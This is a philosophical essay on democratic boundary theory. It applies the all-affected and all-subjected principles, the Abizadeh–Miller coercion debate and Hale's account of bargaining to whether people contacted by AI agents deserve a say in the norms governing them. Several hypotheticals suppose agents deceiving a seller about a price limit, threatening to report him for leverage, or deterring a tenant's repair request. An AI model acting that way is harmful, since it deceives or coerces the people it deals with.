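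The example also shows where the argument from assistants goes wrong. Suppose a salesperson can write 40 decent letters a day. An agent that emails 10,000 bookkeepers a week does the work of 50 salespeople at very little cost. Each email may be as harmless as a letter, but a general permission to write to strangers burdens Ana far more than it did when writing took effort. So "if I may, my agent may" is a fair defence of a single email, but it does not show that the permission should stay as it is.

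Hard bargaining works in much the same way. In a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, Thomas Christiano suggests that people's bargaining power should be in proportion to what they have at stake. In practice, people who badly need a deal often have less power because their alternatives are worse. Chloe needs the order for 300 bowls more than the restaurant group needs her bowls. Christiano's remedies include redistributing resources and regulating how people bargain. These would change the conditions of many deals at once, but none would give Chloe a vote on how the group's agent negotiates this one.

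Either side could abuse the distinction by defining the norm to suit itself. A developer could split its norm on first contact into 50 narrower ones, one for each industry, so that each took only five minutes of Ana's time a year. Ana could treat one email as an instance of the norm that lets strangers write to each other at all. It is more sensible to add up what one body decides on one subject. Fung's test in *The Principle of Affected Interests* (2013) allows for this. The test is whether an organisation regularly or deeply affects a person's important interests, and "regularly" refers to many related decisions rather than one. Ana might qualify on regularity, though it is debatable whether 4.3 hours a year is an important interest.

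Fung limits his principle to organisations partly to answer Nozick, since the woman is not an organisation. This limit does not answer Stilz, because Harvard is an organisation and its rejections affect applicants deeply. But her argument is weaker against a claim to a say in norms. She considers the reply that somebody has to determine how far people's rights to decide extend, and that perhaps everyone affected should. She answers that no vote can legitimately take away certain core rights, including freedom of conscience, privacy and the choice of an occupation. Few people would count a company's freedom to email millions of strangers among these rights, and Ana could cite her own privacy against it.

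### Human customs and written norms

The effects of human salespeople also accumulate. Ana has probably lost many hours to sales calls and leaflets over the years, and nobody suggested that she should have a say in the customs of selling. If small effects can add up to a claim, they must have done so long before there were AI agents.

One possible reply is that nobody adopted those customs. They spread as firms copied one another, so there was no author Ana could have asked to change them. A developer's specification does have an author, who can change what a great many agents do by revising it. Fung notes that people usually direct demands for inclusion at organisations rather than at decisions on their own, because organisations have procedures that can let people in or keep them out.

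Yet a norm's effects can matter even if nobody wrote the norm, because ten emails a week burden Ana equally whether they come from a custom or a specification. Two other chapters that Fung and Gray summarise support this. Clarissa Hayward traces inequality between American school districts to school boards, zoning commissions, estate agents, banks and others, and often to things they never explicitly decided. She still thinks that residents of the disadvantaged districts should have more influence over education in their region. Melissa Lane argues similarly that although everyone contributes to climate change, the people it affects most have a right to more influence. If Hayward and Lane are right, Ana may have had a claim about human sales customs all along, but only a legislature to press it against. Having a few developers write the norms makes her claim easier to meet, but does not create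 it.

The developers also have less control than this suggests, since a developer can permit first contact but the payroll company decides to send the email. Suppose that one developer's models write four of Ana's ten weekly emails. Its permission accounts for about 1.7 hours of her year. If it withdrew the permission and its customers moved to another developer's model, she would still get ten emails a week. Arrhenius's definition bases her stake on the difference between the options, so she would have nothing at stake in that developer's decision. The same would be true of every other developer, so she would have no claim against any of them, although together they could spare her the 4.3 hours.

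Hayward would avoid this result by asking who has power over Ana rather than what each decision does to her, though that is harder to measure. A norm that bound all developers would also avoid it, because no deployer could escape the norm by switching developers. Ana's claim is therefore strongest against a legislature or an industry standard that everyone follows, and weaker against a single company's specification.

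Nozick argues in a footnote that if someone founds a private town on land he acquired justly, people who choose to live there have no right to a say in how he runs it. A platform might defend its control over its own rules in the same way. That argument could apply to Ben, who chose where to advertise his car, but not to Ana, who received the emails without joining any platform.

### Obeying a norm and breaking it

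All of Ana's 4.3 hours come from agents that do what the norm allows. When an agent breaks a norm, the harm supports a different complaint. Suppose the payroll company's norm allows one follow-up and its agent sends six. Ana doesn't object to the norm, which already forbids five of them. She needs someone to enforce it and perhaps to compensate her. A say in the norm's wording would give her neither enforcement nor compensation, so an agent's failure to follow its instructions is weak evidence that outsiders should help write them.

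Either the norm or the agent could be responsible for Dev's lack of heating. If he has no heating because he hasn't sent the photograph that the management company requires, the agent has obeyed and the norm is to blame. If he has sent it and the agent overlooks it, the norm may be good. Dev may be unable to tell which has happened unless the company publishes its instructions.

Breaches still affect how much people have at stake in a norm, because whoever adopts it can often predict roughly how well agents will follow it. Suppose that a norm requiring consent would stop nine of Ana's ten weekly emails, and that careless or dishonest deployers would keep sending the tenth. Choosing that norm over the permissive one would save her 3.9 hours a year, rather than the 4.3 that full compliance would save. The remaining 26 minutes depend on a separate decision about how much to spend on catching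 offenders. If the threshold for having a say were an hour a year, she would have a claim to a say in the norm but not in its enforcement.

When a norm is vague, it may be impossible to say whether an agent has obeyed it. If a specification forbids agents from contacting strangers "excessively", four follow-ups might or might not break the rule. If the specification doesn't set a limit, the deployer will, or the agent will decide case by case. A say in the wording would then be worth little to Ana, because the deployer or the agent would decide later how many messages she gets.

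## Subjection as coercion: Abizadeh's argument and Miller's reply

Ana's claim to a say depended on how many emails one counts together and on who could stop them. The all-subjected principle avoids this counting because it depends on the power someone has over a person, not on what she loses from a decision. But theorists disagree about what it means to be subject to a decision. On one reading, a person is subject to it if somebody will use force to make her comply, or threatens to. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh made the best-known argument based on this reading in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He writes about foreigners whom a state keeps out. Like the counterparties of AI agents, they are not consulted when other people decide how to deal with them.

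### The argument in five steps

Abizadeh takes his idea of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous person has, to some degree, control over her own life. She needs the mental capacity to make plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, which means that nobody subjects her to his will by coercion or manipulation. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a claim to autonomy, which is the core value of both liberalism and democracy.
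2. Coercion always invades autonomy. It may leave a person's mind and most of her options intact, but it always reduces her independence.
3. A state must therefore justify its coercive power to everyone it coerces, and in a democracy these people must be able to take part, as free equals, in deciding how the state uses that power.
4. A state's border regime coerces foreigners as well as members.
5. So a state owes foreigners a part in deciding its border regime.

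Democrats and liberals, as Abizadeh uses these words, differ over the third step. A liberal could be satisfied with laws written by an enlightened autocrat if they treated everyone's interests fairly, but a democrat could not, because the people living under those laws had no part in making them. Abizadeh argues that anyone who believes in democracy for citizens must also accept the conclusion about foreigners, though he does not defend democracy itself.

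Abizadeh does not require that everyone have an equal say. Foreigners for whom entry has little value would get the least, people who need to enter in order to have adequate options would get much more, and citizens might get the most. This resembles the all-affected principle, except that Abizadeh counts people's stakes only if they are already subject to coercion. On this argument, someone whom nobody coerces has no claim to a say, even if they have a great deal to lose.

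The first step is as easy to accept when applied to counterparties as when applied to foreigners. It is less clear whether an agent coerces the people it deals with, and whether the companies that write its norms have the kind of power the third step concerns.

### Threats to people who never planned to come

The fourth step seems false of a Zambian who has never thought of moving to the United States. Abizadeh replies that a person can be subject to coercion without actually being coerced. Laws against murder threaten everyone with prison, including people who have no wish to kill.

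States coerce through acts, as when a guard holds someone back, and through threats. On his definition, P's threat can subject Q to coercion only if it meets four conditions:

- P tells Q that he will cause some outcome X if she does A.
- Q believes that doing A and suffering X would be worse for her than avoiding both.
- P makes the threat because he thinks X gives her a reason not to do A.
- Q believes that P can cause X and will do so if she does A.

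These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The threat is coercive if X also involves physical force against Q. In a footnote, Abizadeh adds that it is also coercive if X leaves Q without an adequate range of valuable options or removes an option fundamental to her plans. These alternatives matter a great deal for AI agents, which have no guards to use force.

A person who is threatened with a consequence for doing something is actually coerced only if she refrains from doing it, at least partly to avoid that consequence. The Zambian refrains from crossing the American border for reasons other than the threat, so he is subject to American coercion without actually being coerced.

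The first condition excludes many of the instructions that deployers give agents. If a buyer tells his agent to walk away from any price above $5,500 and Ben does not know this, the instruction does not threaten Ben, because it puts no pressure on him. In a later paper, *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Abizadeh argues that secret orders to use force, by contrast, subject a person to coercion as much as a published law does, because officers stand ready to act on them.

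### A demos without fixed borders

Many democrats would object that a people's right to govern itself includes deciding whom to admit. Abizadeh answers that they are assuming we already know who the people are. Whelan had shown that a people cannot settle its own membership by voting. Abizadeh adds that a state that draws a border exercises power over those it leaves out, so it cannot justify the border by consulting only those inside.

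He blames both problems on the idea that a people exists before politics and that its will makes power legitimate. He proposes instead that power is legitimate when those subject to it can justify it to one another. Nobody is then excluded in advance, and the demos is "in principle unbounded". This does not require a world vote on every border, since the United States and Mexico might decide some matters jointly, or a global institution might delegate control to each state. *On the Demos and its Kin* (2012) extends the point to nationalism. Nationalists who define a people by its culture cannot say where the culture ends without relying on politics, so they appeal to ancestry instead. Democrats who take the people as given end up relying on the nation.

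Michael James, a political scientist, gives a more historical account in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*. Kings and conquerors drew most borders, and people later demanded democracy from the states that already ruled them. On this view, politics formed each people before it became democratic, and its membership never required everyone's agreement. This explains where existing electorates came from but does not justify them to outsiders, and James acknowledges that it means accepting some borders drawn for racist or imperial reasons.

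The companies behind the Personal Agent Protocol could not answer Abizadeh by saying that the standard is their own affair, since that would assume that outsiders have no claim. But outsiders must still show that the companies exercise coercive power over them, because an unbounded demos does not by itself give them a claim.

### Miller's distinction between coercion and prevention

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, accepts that border controls restrict freedom but denies that they entitle foreigners to a democratic say. He defines coercion as forcing someone to do a fairly specific thing by threatening bad consequences (quoted in Nguyen 2014, *The Debate of Immigration*). A mugger who demands cash at knifepoint coerces his victim. Prevention stops someone from doing one thing and leaves other options open. For example, Peter invites Jane to a Thai restaurant,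 and she says she will have dinner with him only if he chooses somewhere else. She has ruled out the evening he wanted, but he still has many other options and is not under her control.

Miller thinks that a state that closes its border is mostly preventing people from entering rather than coercing them. He accepts that guards coerce a man when they handcuff him and put him on a plane. Until then, the man faces only "hypothetical coercion", which he would suffer if he tried to enter. Miller thinks prevention needs some justification, but that it gives people a claim to a democratic say only if it leaves them without an adequate range of options.

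Abizadeh replies that the restaurant example leaves out the threat of force. Suppose Jane threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he eats at the Thai restaurant. She is coercing him even though every other restaurant is still open to him. Miller's distinction would also exempt laws against murder from the need for democratic justification, because they too forbid one thing and leave others open. In 1989 Miller himself criticised the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that a threat people can avoid does not coerce them, arguing that a person who changes her behaviour because of a threat has been coerced even if she escapes the penalty.

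This seems right about force. Nguyen points out another odd result of Miller's view. If two states had the same border controls, only the one that foreigners wanted to enter would be coercing anybody.

Abizadeh accepts, as Miller does, that Jane's original condition neither coerces Peter nor invades his autonomy. This is the most important point for counterparties, because AI agents mostly do what Jane did and state the terms on which they will deal with someone.

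Calling a harsh policy "prevention" can still make it sound mild. *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (Mendoza 2020) says that Miller's later work treats prevention and coercion as ends of a spectrum. Mendoza applies this to an American policy, begun in 1994, of making the crossing from Mexico so dangerous that migrants would not attempt it. He cites a count of at least 3,218 deaths in about a decade. On Miller's account, the policy would still be mostly preventative because the migrants could have stayed at home.

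Dev faces a much milder version of the same technique. The management company's agent neither forbids him to request a repair nor refuses the request, but it asks for photographs and then for the model number, and a tenant who gives up has no heating. Miller distinguishes between denying people their rights and deterring them from exercising those rights, and he counts only denial as unjust. His example, as Mendoza reports it, is an undocumented immigrant who avoids public services for fear of deportation. The distinction is harder to defend in Dev's case, because he has nothing to hide and the obstacle is the procedure itself.

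### How far a threat reaches and how long it lasts

James sides with Abizadeh against Miller on what coercion is, but doubts that border laws subject everyone on earth to it. When he taught in a maximum-security prison years ago, he had to submit personal details in advance and let guards search him. He is not subject to the power of the maximum-security prison in his own town when he cycles past it, though he would be if he applied to visit. Similarly, a Zambian becomes subject to American border law once he takes steps towards coming to the United States, such as applying for a visa.

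James also imagines a Canadian woman who wants to have an abortion in Colombia, where abortion was then a crime. He thinks Colombian law does not coerce her while she is in Ontario. Abizadeh had considered a similar case and argued that domestic laws normally address only people inside a country, whereas a border law by its nature addresses outsiders. That difference is real, but it concerns only whom the law addresses. A threat that nobody can carry out against a person unless she approaches the border seems to limit her independence much less than one she lives under every day.

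James would give a democratic say only to people who are subject to a state's coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist agrees to the local laws for a fortnight and can leave, but a long-term resident cannot easily leave and needs a continuing say because the coercion continues.

Marco Miglino also wants a test for when coercion matters, but his leads to a much larger electorate. Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, scales a person's say to three things:

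- the importance of the part of life in which she is coerced
- the number of coercive decisions she has to obey
- how long the threat lasts

Importance and duration are both necessary for a claim to a say, but a single decision can meet both conditions. A state that made everyone wear a uniform every day would owe them a say in that one rule. A tourist who would face ten years in prison for smoking has no such claim, because she gets her freedom back when she goes home. Migration rules affect where people may live for as long as the rules last, so Miglino concludes that everyone in the world should have a say in them.

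He rejects Miller's idea that an adequate range of options is enough for autonomy. If a monarch chose which careers people could consider, they would be subject to his will even if the list were long. Miglino adds that being unable to afford an Aston Martin does not violate his autonomy, but that another person's decision that he may not have one would. Taken literally, this implies that the woman in Nozick's example violates her suitors' autonomy, because she decides that they may not marry her. Miglino's principle avoids this result only because it is limited to coercive decisions, so the intention to close an option cannot be what distinguishes the two cases.

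If counterparties were subject to coercion, both tests would favour Dev. Housing is important, the photograph rule applies for as long as he rents the flat, and he cannot easily leave. Ben's negotiation will be over within days. Chloe's livelihood is important, but she is considering a single order. If every large buyer imposed the same terms, however, they would affect her for years.

### Hard bargaining, threats and contracts

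When the buyer's agent stops answering Ben, it refuses to deal, as Jane did, and neither Abizadeh nor Miller would call this coercion. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010), a blog post on their dispute, compares prevention in Miller's sense to turning down a marriage proposal, which leaves the suitor free to marry someone else.

A take-it-or-leave-it offer is harder to classify. The restaurant group's agent tells Chloe to accept sixty days by Friday or lose the order. It demands one specific act from her, as the mugger does, and its message meets all four of Abizadeh's conditions. But the threatened consequence isn't bad enough to make the offer coercive, since the group threatens no force and Chloe has other customers. If she would have to close her workshop without the order, the ultimatum might be coercive under one of the alternatives in Abizadeh's footnote.

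That seems too quick, because the group never owed her an order. Nozick's essay on coercion separates threats from offers by comparing the consequence with what the person could otherwise expect. If the order lapses, Chloe is back where she was before the agent wrote, so the agent has made a hard offer. Suppose instead she has already delivered the bowls at an agreed price, and the agent refuses to pay unless she takes a third off. It is then threatening to withhold money she is owed.

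By this standard, Dev has the strongest complaint. His landlord owes him a working boiler, the agent demands a specific act, and his flat stays cold if he refuses. Both Abizadeh and Miller could call this coercive if going without heating left him with no adequate options. Ana has received no threat, so nobody is coercing her, however often the agent writes. Ben worries that the agent may be bluffing about a price limit, which would be deception. For Raz, independence requires freedom from manipulation as well as coercion, so lying to Ben might still invade his autonomy. Abizadeh rests his argument on coercion alone and leaves open whether power exercised through manipulation needs justifying.

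Whether a threat to report someone is coercive can depend on what the report would lead to. Suppose the agent discovers that Ben's advert omits an old accident and says it will report him unless he accepts $4,800. If it would report him to the marketplace, he risks losing his account but can sell the car elsewhere, so Abizadeh's conditions probably exclude the threat. If it would report him to the police for fraud, he could face arrest, which involves force. Miller's definition might cover both threats, because the agent is demanding one specific act, but losing an account may not be bad enough to count. It makes no difference that the agent may be free to report Ben, since it is using the threat to get a cheaper car.

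A threat to sue openly invokes the state's power. Suppose Ben agrees to sell for $5,500, then sells to a neighbour for $6,000, and the agent writes that its buyer will go to court. The court can order Ben to pay, and officers can take his property and use force if he resists. Abizadeh would call this coercion, and so would Miller, because the order demands a specific act. But Abizadeh does not think people must justify themselves democratically each time they rely on a law. A householder may call the police to remove a trespasser without holding a vote, as long as those subject to the law of trespass could take part in making it. The buyer may therefore sue, and Ben's claim is to a say in making contract law.

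The same is true of a contract that nobody has broken. Once Chloe signs, courts will hold her to the delivery date and require the group to pay on day sixty. Before she signs, she faces only what Miller calls hypothetical coercion. James would add that she accepted the terms voluntarily and for one order, though he might hesitate if every restaurant insisted on them.

### Hale and the law behind the bargain

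If courts enforce the contract, the law also affects the bargaining that leads to it. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, argued this in a 1923 article, *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. Consider a man who needs food and owns nothing. The law forbids him to take other people's food or grow his own on their land, and the police will enforce this. So although the law does not order him to work for anyone, he has to meet some owner's terms to eat, which usually means working for wages. The owner can set those terms because the state is ready to use force to keep everyone else from using the owner's property without permission.

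Hale thought that factory owners and workers put pressure on each other. An owner needs workers and cannot legally compel them to come, so they can threaten to stay away. People's incomes result from this mutual coercion, and the law largely determines how much pressure each side can apply. Hale was attacking the belief that a government coerces people only when it interferes with the market. He did not think that calling a bargain coercive condemned it.

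On Hale's view, even refusing to deal is coercive. The restaurant group can hold out for sixty days because Chloe may not take its money, and she can hold out for payment because the group may not take her bowls. Ben is also coercing the buyer, who may not drive the hatchback away without his consent. Abizadeh does not have to go this far. He already holds that property laws are coercive and need democratic justification, so he can agree with Hale about the law and still deny that the group is coercing Chloe.

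Together, the two arguments give Chloe a claim to a say in the law of property and contract. A legislature could limit payment terms to thirty days, or decide when an agent's statements bind its principal. But if she is a citizen, she can already vote for the people who make these laws. The arguments would give her something new if the group were abroad and its terms applied its own country's law. A state in which she had no vote would then determine her rights, which is close to the position of Abizadeh's foreigners.

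Hale's argument is harder to use against whoever writes an agent's norms. A company that tells its agent to issue ultimatums is arguably deciding how to use public power, since the state enforces owners' rights, but so is every shopkeeper who sets a price. If this gave Chloe a say in the group's instructions, it would also give the buyer a say in what Ben asks for his car. A developer also cannot change the legal rights that give the group its advantage. If it forbade its agents to issue ultimatums, a purchasing manager could send Chloe the same terms by hand. Hale's argument therefore supports a claim against lawmakers, who could bind both the manager and the agent.

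The blog post on the dispute objects to Abizadeh and Miller's shared assumption that coercion intrudes on people who were free without it. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* explains that, for Kant, people can be free together only under laws that someone enforces. Without contract law, for example, Chloe could hardly risk making 300 bowls for a stranger who will pay two months later. But she can want courts to enforce contracts and still want a say in which terms they enforce.

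### Whether the coercer must hold political power

The management company's agent may be coercing Dev, but the third step of Abizadeh's argument concerns political power. He applies it to states because people need some state coercion to protect their autonomy, so they have to decide together how much of it to have and on what terms. A mugger's victims don't face that decision, because they want him to stop, and he would still be mugging them if he gave them a vote on how he did it. Abizadeh says that private threats of violence are a matter for democratically made laws. Likewise, if an agent threatens Ben with the police to get a lower price, Ben needs a law against extortion more than a say in the agent's instructions.

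Developers are further from political power than deployers in one respect, because a specification that permits ultimatums does not itself threaten anyone. Abizadeh counts a law that authorises officers to use force as coercive even before any officer acts. One might compare this to a developer authorising its agents to make threats, but the developer has no officers, and agents that threatened people with arrest would be relying on the state's police, whom the developer does not control.

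Dev's case fits neither model well. Somebody has to decide how tenants report faults, so he cannot simply demand that the company stop, as he could with a mugger. The company also has no police, but it controls something he needs and can ask a court to evict him. This power could be called political because tenants cannot escape it, but the argument would then rest on their dependence rather than on coercion. It would come close to the republican objection to domination, which Abizadeh says his idea of independence closely mirrors.

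If Dev's landlord were the city council, the third step would apply directly. The photograph rule would be a public body's rule, and the council could use the courts and their officers against tenants who defied it. Most tenants could already vote for the council. Abizadeh and James would both say that a foreign national who had lived there for years without a vote should have one.

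## Subjection as being bound by a rule

A rule can bind people whom nobody will coerce. Sweden's law against jaywalking carries no fine, but pedestrians still have a duty to obey it. Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius, in a chapter of Bowman, treat this kind of duty as central to the standard form of the all-subjected principle, which says that all and only the people a law would bind should have a vote on it. Nobody is coercing Ana, but she might still have a claim if the norms for agents bind her.

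### Rule-makers and rule-takers

The principle draws on Rousseau and Kant's idea that autonomous people must give laws to themselves. A group governs itself when the people who make its rules are the same people who have to follow them. Apartheid South Africa violated this ideal completely when it let only non-black people vote on laws that applied only to black people. Whitt (2017), in *Felon Disenfranchisement and Democratic Legitimacy*, uses the principle to argue that liberal democracies undermine their own legitimacy when they deny prisoners the vote. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, an article on international law, applies a similar idea to whole peoples, arguing that a state violates a foreign people's right to self-determination when it subjects them to laws they have not freely endorsed. We don't need to measure anyone's losses in any of these cases. Having to obey the tax laws is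 enough to give a prisoner a claim to a vote, even if he pays little tax.

Vuko Andrić turns the idea into a deductive argument in his chapter of Bowman. He starts from the claim that democracy is government of the people by the same people, which he thinks is true by definition. The matching ideal is that a group should be entitled to govern itself. A group governs itself when the people who make a decision are exactly the people it governs. Andrić writes this as i ∈ A ↔ i ∈ B for every person i, where A is the group that decides and B is the group it governs. So the people whom a decision would govern should be entitled to make it. Democratic decisions give each member of the deciding group an equal right to take part, so a person should be entitled to take part if and only if the decision governs them (i ∈ B).

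To govern people, in this argument, is to bind or coerce them. But the same reasoning yields the all-affected principle if one starts from the ideal that a group should determine its own affairs, and counts as its affairs whatever affects its members' interests. Andrić therefore needs a reason to prefer his own starting point, and he looks for one in four decisions that state A might make:

- to subsidise its timber industry, when state B's economy would gain from a subsidy for metal
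- to demolish a church that B's citizens consider holy
- to go to war with B
- to build heavy industry where the wind will carry the pollution into B

Intuitively, A may make the first two decisions alone but not the war or pollution decisions, so the war and pollution cases seem to favour the all-affected principle. Andrić replies that if B's citizens had a vote and A's larger population outvoted them, the war and the pollution would still be wrong. He concludes that the lack of a vote was not what made them wrong.

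This reply proves less than Andrić thinks, because a decision can be wrong for two reasons at once, and removing one doesn't remove the other. Still, it helps separate Ana's complaints. A norm that let agents claim to be human would wrong her even if she had voted on it and lost. But reasonable people can disagree about the number of follow-up emails, and her complaint there may be mainly that other people settled it without her.

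Another objection is that a single vote among millions does not make anyone self-governing. Andrić accepts this and says that it is the group that governs itself. Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen answer that a group would still govern itself if one member lost her vote, so its self-government cannot explain why she should have one. Andrić thinks they are treating self-government like a heap of sand, which is still a heap without one grain. He suggests it may be more like an exam, where one wrong answer means less than full marks. This view gives a reason to include everyone, though a rather weak one in a large group, where leaving out one voter reduces self-government very little.

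### Liability, application and enforcement

The argument leaves open what it takes for a law to govern someone. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that even the most credible account of this has serious difficulties. Their chapter in Bowman considers three definitions.

On the narrowest definition, you are subject to a law if you would be liable to prosecution for breaking it. "Liable" here means answerable in court, however unlikely prosecution is. In 2012, for example, the Obama administration announced that it would not prosecute or expel certain people whose families had brought them to the United States illegally as children, but they were still subject to American immigration law. If a statute required agents to say that they are AIs, the payroll company would be subject to it on this definition, but Ana would not, because nothing she could do would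 break it.

A broader definition covers laws that give people powers as well as laws that impose duties. Under it, you are subject to the law on wills because courts will apply it to your will if you follow the required steps. Goodin and Arrhenius also imagine an Australian author whose contract with a British publisher is governed by the laws of England and Wales. They ask whether this should give her a vote on all British laws or only on English contract law. Chloe would be in the same position if she signed a foreign restaurant group's terms.

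This definition might even cover Ana, in a way that Goodin and Arrhenius do not discuss. Suppose the norm is that an agent must say it is an AI when asked. By asking, Ana creates a duty to answer. If this counts as using a legal power, she is subject to the norm as a recipient. But Goodin and Arrhenius suggest that people may not need a say in laws that only give them powers, since such laws do not constrain them. The result would also be odd, because if agents had to identify themselves in every message, Ana would be better protected but would lose her vote, since she would no longer have to ask.

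Under the remaining definition, you are subject to a law if breaking it would expose you to the coercive institutions that enforce it. Some theorists hope that this will keep the electorate small, but Goodin and Arrhenius doubt it. If an Australian runs a betting website in Sweden against Swedish law, the authorities there can shut the site down, even if they cannot fine or imprison him. They could also shut down a foreign company's sales agent, so the company would be subject to Swedish law. Ana would not be, because she has no agent for them to shut down.

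Some laws apply to everyone on earth. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016) that many states claim such authority over foreigners, so the all-subjected principle leads to a much larger electorate than its defenders expect. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, thinks this result is right, because a state that makes laws for foreigners governs them and should either give them a say or stop. Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, a state that stopped would still owe foreigners a say, because it could have made laws that affect them.

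A legislature could avoid owing foreigners a say in the same way, by placing duties only on companies within its borders. Under the all-subjected principle, it would then owe them no say even if those companies' agents wrote only to foreigners.

### Narrow, wide and mixed scope

Most laws apply only under certain conditions, and philosophers disagree about whether a law binds people who do not meet them. In 1917 Congress required men in the United States aged 21 to 30 to register for conscription. Let J mean that a person lives in the United States, C that the person is a man aged 21 to 30, A that the person registers, and O that the law requires something. Goodin and Arrhenius distinguish three readings, which one can write as follows:

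- **Narrow scope:** for every x, if Jx and Cx, then O(Ax).
- **Wide scope:** for every x, O(if Jx and Cx, then Ax).
- **Mixed scope:** for every x, if Jx, then O(if Cx, then Ax).

On the narrow reading, the law binds only men in their twenties who live in the United States, so the all-subjected principle would let only them vote on it. On the wide reading, the law also binds a grandmother in Denmark, because it requires her to register if she is a man in his twenties living in the United States. She complies without doing anything, but on this reading she is still subject to the law and should have a vote. The mixed reading gives a vote to everyone in the United States, whatever their age or sex, and to nobody else.

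The philosopher Mark Schroeder describes a similar contrast when writing about Kant. Advice to count your calories if you want to lose weight applies only to people with that aim, while a requirement to take the necessary means to your ends, whatever they are, applies to every rational agent.

The mixed reading comes closest to the electorates that democracies already have. A narrow reading of Sweden's seat belt law, for example, would take votes away from people who never drive, while a wide reading would give votes to everyone abroad. But Goodin and Arrhenius point out that defenders of the all-subjected principle often recommend it because it fits existing practice better than the all-affected principle does. If those defenders also choose a reading of the principle for that reason, their argument is circular.

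Scope also matters to Abizadeh's argument about borders. Critics object that if border laws coerce foreigners who never plan to come, so do domestic laws, since they also require foreigners to do certain things if they come. In a paper on the logical structure of coercive laws, Abizadeh answers that limits on a law's jurisdiction have narrow scope, so a law for people inside a country requires nothing of people outside it. In *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, Inoue (2024) finds this implausible and proposes that a person has a claim if a law binds her on either the narrow reading or a qualified version of the wide reading.

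The dispute makes little difference to someone like Ana, who may well live in the same country as the payroll company. On the narrow reading, a norm for people who run agents does not bind her because she does not run one.

### Who is bound when a rule addresses software

Suppose a legislature enacts the norm that an agent must say it is an AI when asked. The sentence is about software, but software need not be its norm-subject. A law that lorries must have working brakes binds whoever has to maintain the lorries, and we can identify them by asking whom a court would hold responsible if the brakes failed. Nobody can prosecute an AI sales agent. If officials shut one down, they act against the company that runs it, just as the Swedish authorities would act against the owner of the betting site.

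William Cobbett, an English political writer, used this kind of reasoning in 1830 to deny the vote to people he called insane. He argued that they had no duties under the law and could not break it. This is a poor reason to exclude human beings, whose lives the laws can still improve or ruin, but a better reason to exclude software, at least if software has no interests of its own. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also in Bowman, require members of a demos to have both agency and patiency, which roughly means that they can act and can be wronged.

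So the norm binds people or companies, but its wording does not specify which. When Fo contacts a seller for Megan Roszak, a legislature could put the duty on the developer (the company whose model Fo runs on), the deployer (Wajo) or the principal (Roszak). If the duty fell on principals, the more than 10 million people who have set up Muse would have a claim to vote on the norm, whereas if it fell on developers, a few companies would. None of these versions would bind a receptionist who asks whether she is talking to a machine, though she would get the same answer under each.

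This brings back the circularity that Goodin found in the all-affected principle. If only deployers vote, they may choose the version that binds developers, who had no vote. The legislature could avoid this by including everyone who would be bound by any version under discussion. But it would have no reason to include receptionists until it discussed a version that put a duty on them.

Suppose the legislature puts the duty on deployers in its own country. J now means that a person lives in the country, C that she runs an agent, and A that she makes sure it answers truthfully. The three readings give these results:

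| Reading | The payroll company's owner | Ana, in the same country | Ana, if she lived abroad | A resident no agent ever contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Bound | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| Mixed | Bound | Bound, should she run an agent | Not bound | Bound, should he run an agent |
| Wide | Bound | Bound, should she run an agent | Bound, should she move there and run an agent | Bound, should he run an agent |

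Ana has a vote under the mixed and wide readings, but not under the narrow one. She has it only because the law sets rules she must follow if she ever runs an agent, so she would have it even if no agent had ever written to her.

### Sausages, pollution and the wrong reason for a vote

Goodin and Arrhenius find the same problem in ordinary laws. Suppose Bavaria regulates how people may make sausages. On the narrow reading, only sausage-makers are subject to the law, so people who eat the sausages should have no vote on it. The same reading would let polluters vote on a law about water pollution but exclude the people who drink the water. Goodin and Arrhenius call this a serious embarrassment for the all-subjected principle. The wide reading gives the sausage-eaters a vote because they might start making sausages, but this is the wrong reason, since they are worried that a badly made sausage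 might poison them.

The reason Ana is entitled to a vote matters because the people whom agents contact may not be the people whom the norm conditionally binds. When they are the same people, Ana can use her vote to protect herself from agents, whatever entitled her to it. But agents can easily write across borders. Suppose that Ana lives abroad and gets ten emails a week from agents of companies in the country that makes the norm. On the mixed reading, a resident who has never heard from an agent can vote on whether those agents must identify themselves, but Ana cannot. The wide reading would include her, but only along with everyone else on earth.

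The reason also matters if people should have more say the more they are subjected. Goodin and Arrhenius argue that subjection comes in degrees. One measure is how long it lasts, which James and Miglino also consider. Another is how close a person is to meeting a law's conditions. A 17-year-old American male will have to register for conscription when he turns 18, without doing anything to bring this about. A Bavarian who makes no sausages becomes subject to the sausage law only if he chooses to start making them, and a German from Saxony would probably have to move to Bavaria first.

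By this measure, a restaurant owner who is about to buy a booking agent is nearly subject to the norm on disclosure. A retired man who will never run an agent, but whom agents telephone every day, is hardly subject to it. Ana is in between, since her firm may one day want an agent to chase unpaid invoices. If people had a say in proportion to how subject they were, the payroll company's owner would have the most and the retired man almost none, even though he probably needs to know whether he is talking to a person more than any of the others do.

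Ana's claim as a possible deployer is further weakened because she can avoid the duty of disclosure by never running an agent, which leaves her little ground for complaint about it. In tort law, a person who builds a house beside an existing factory may have no claim for its fumes, because he came to the nuisance. Goodin and Arrhenius compare this to someone who runs betting websites and moves to Sweden knowing that the law there forbids them. He could have avoided the law by staying away. Ana cannot avoid the emails as easily as the duty, but that makes no difference under the all-subjected principle.

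### Subjection to a whole legal system

Defenders of the all-subjected principle can avoid many of these results if they don't apply it one law at a time. David Miller would give a vote to people who are subject to a significant proportion of a state's laws. Another version gives a vote to people who are subject to the legal system as a whole. Bavarians who make no sausages can then vote on the sausage law because they live under Bavarian law in general, while an Australian with a betting site in Sweden cannot vote on Swedish laws.

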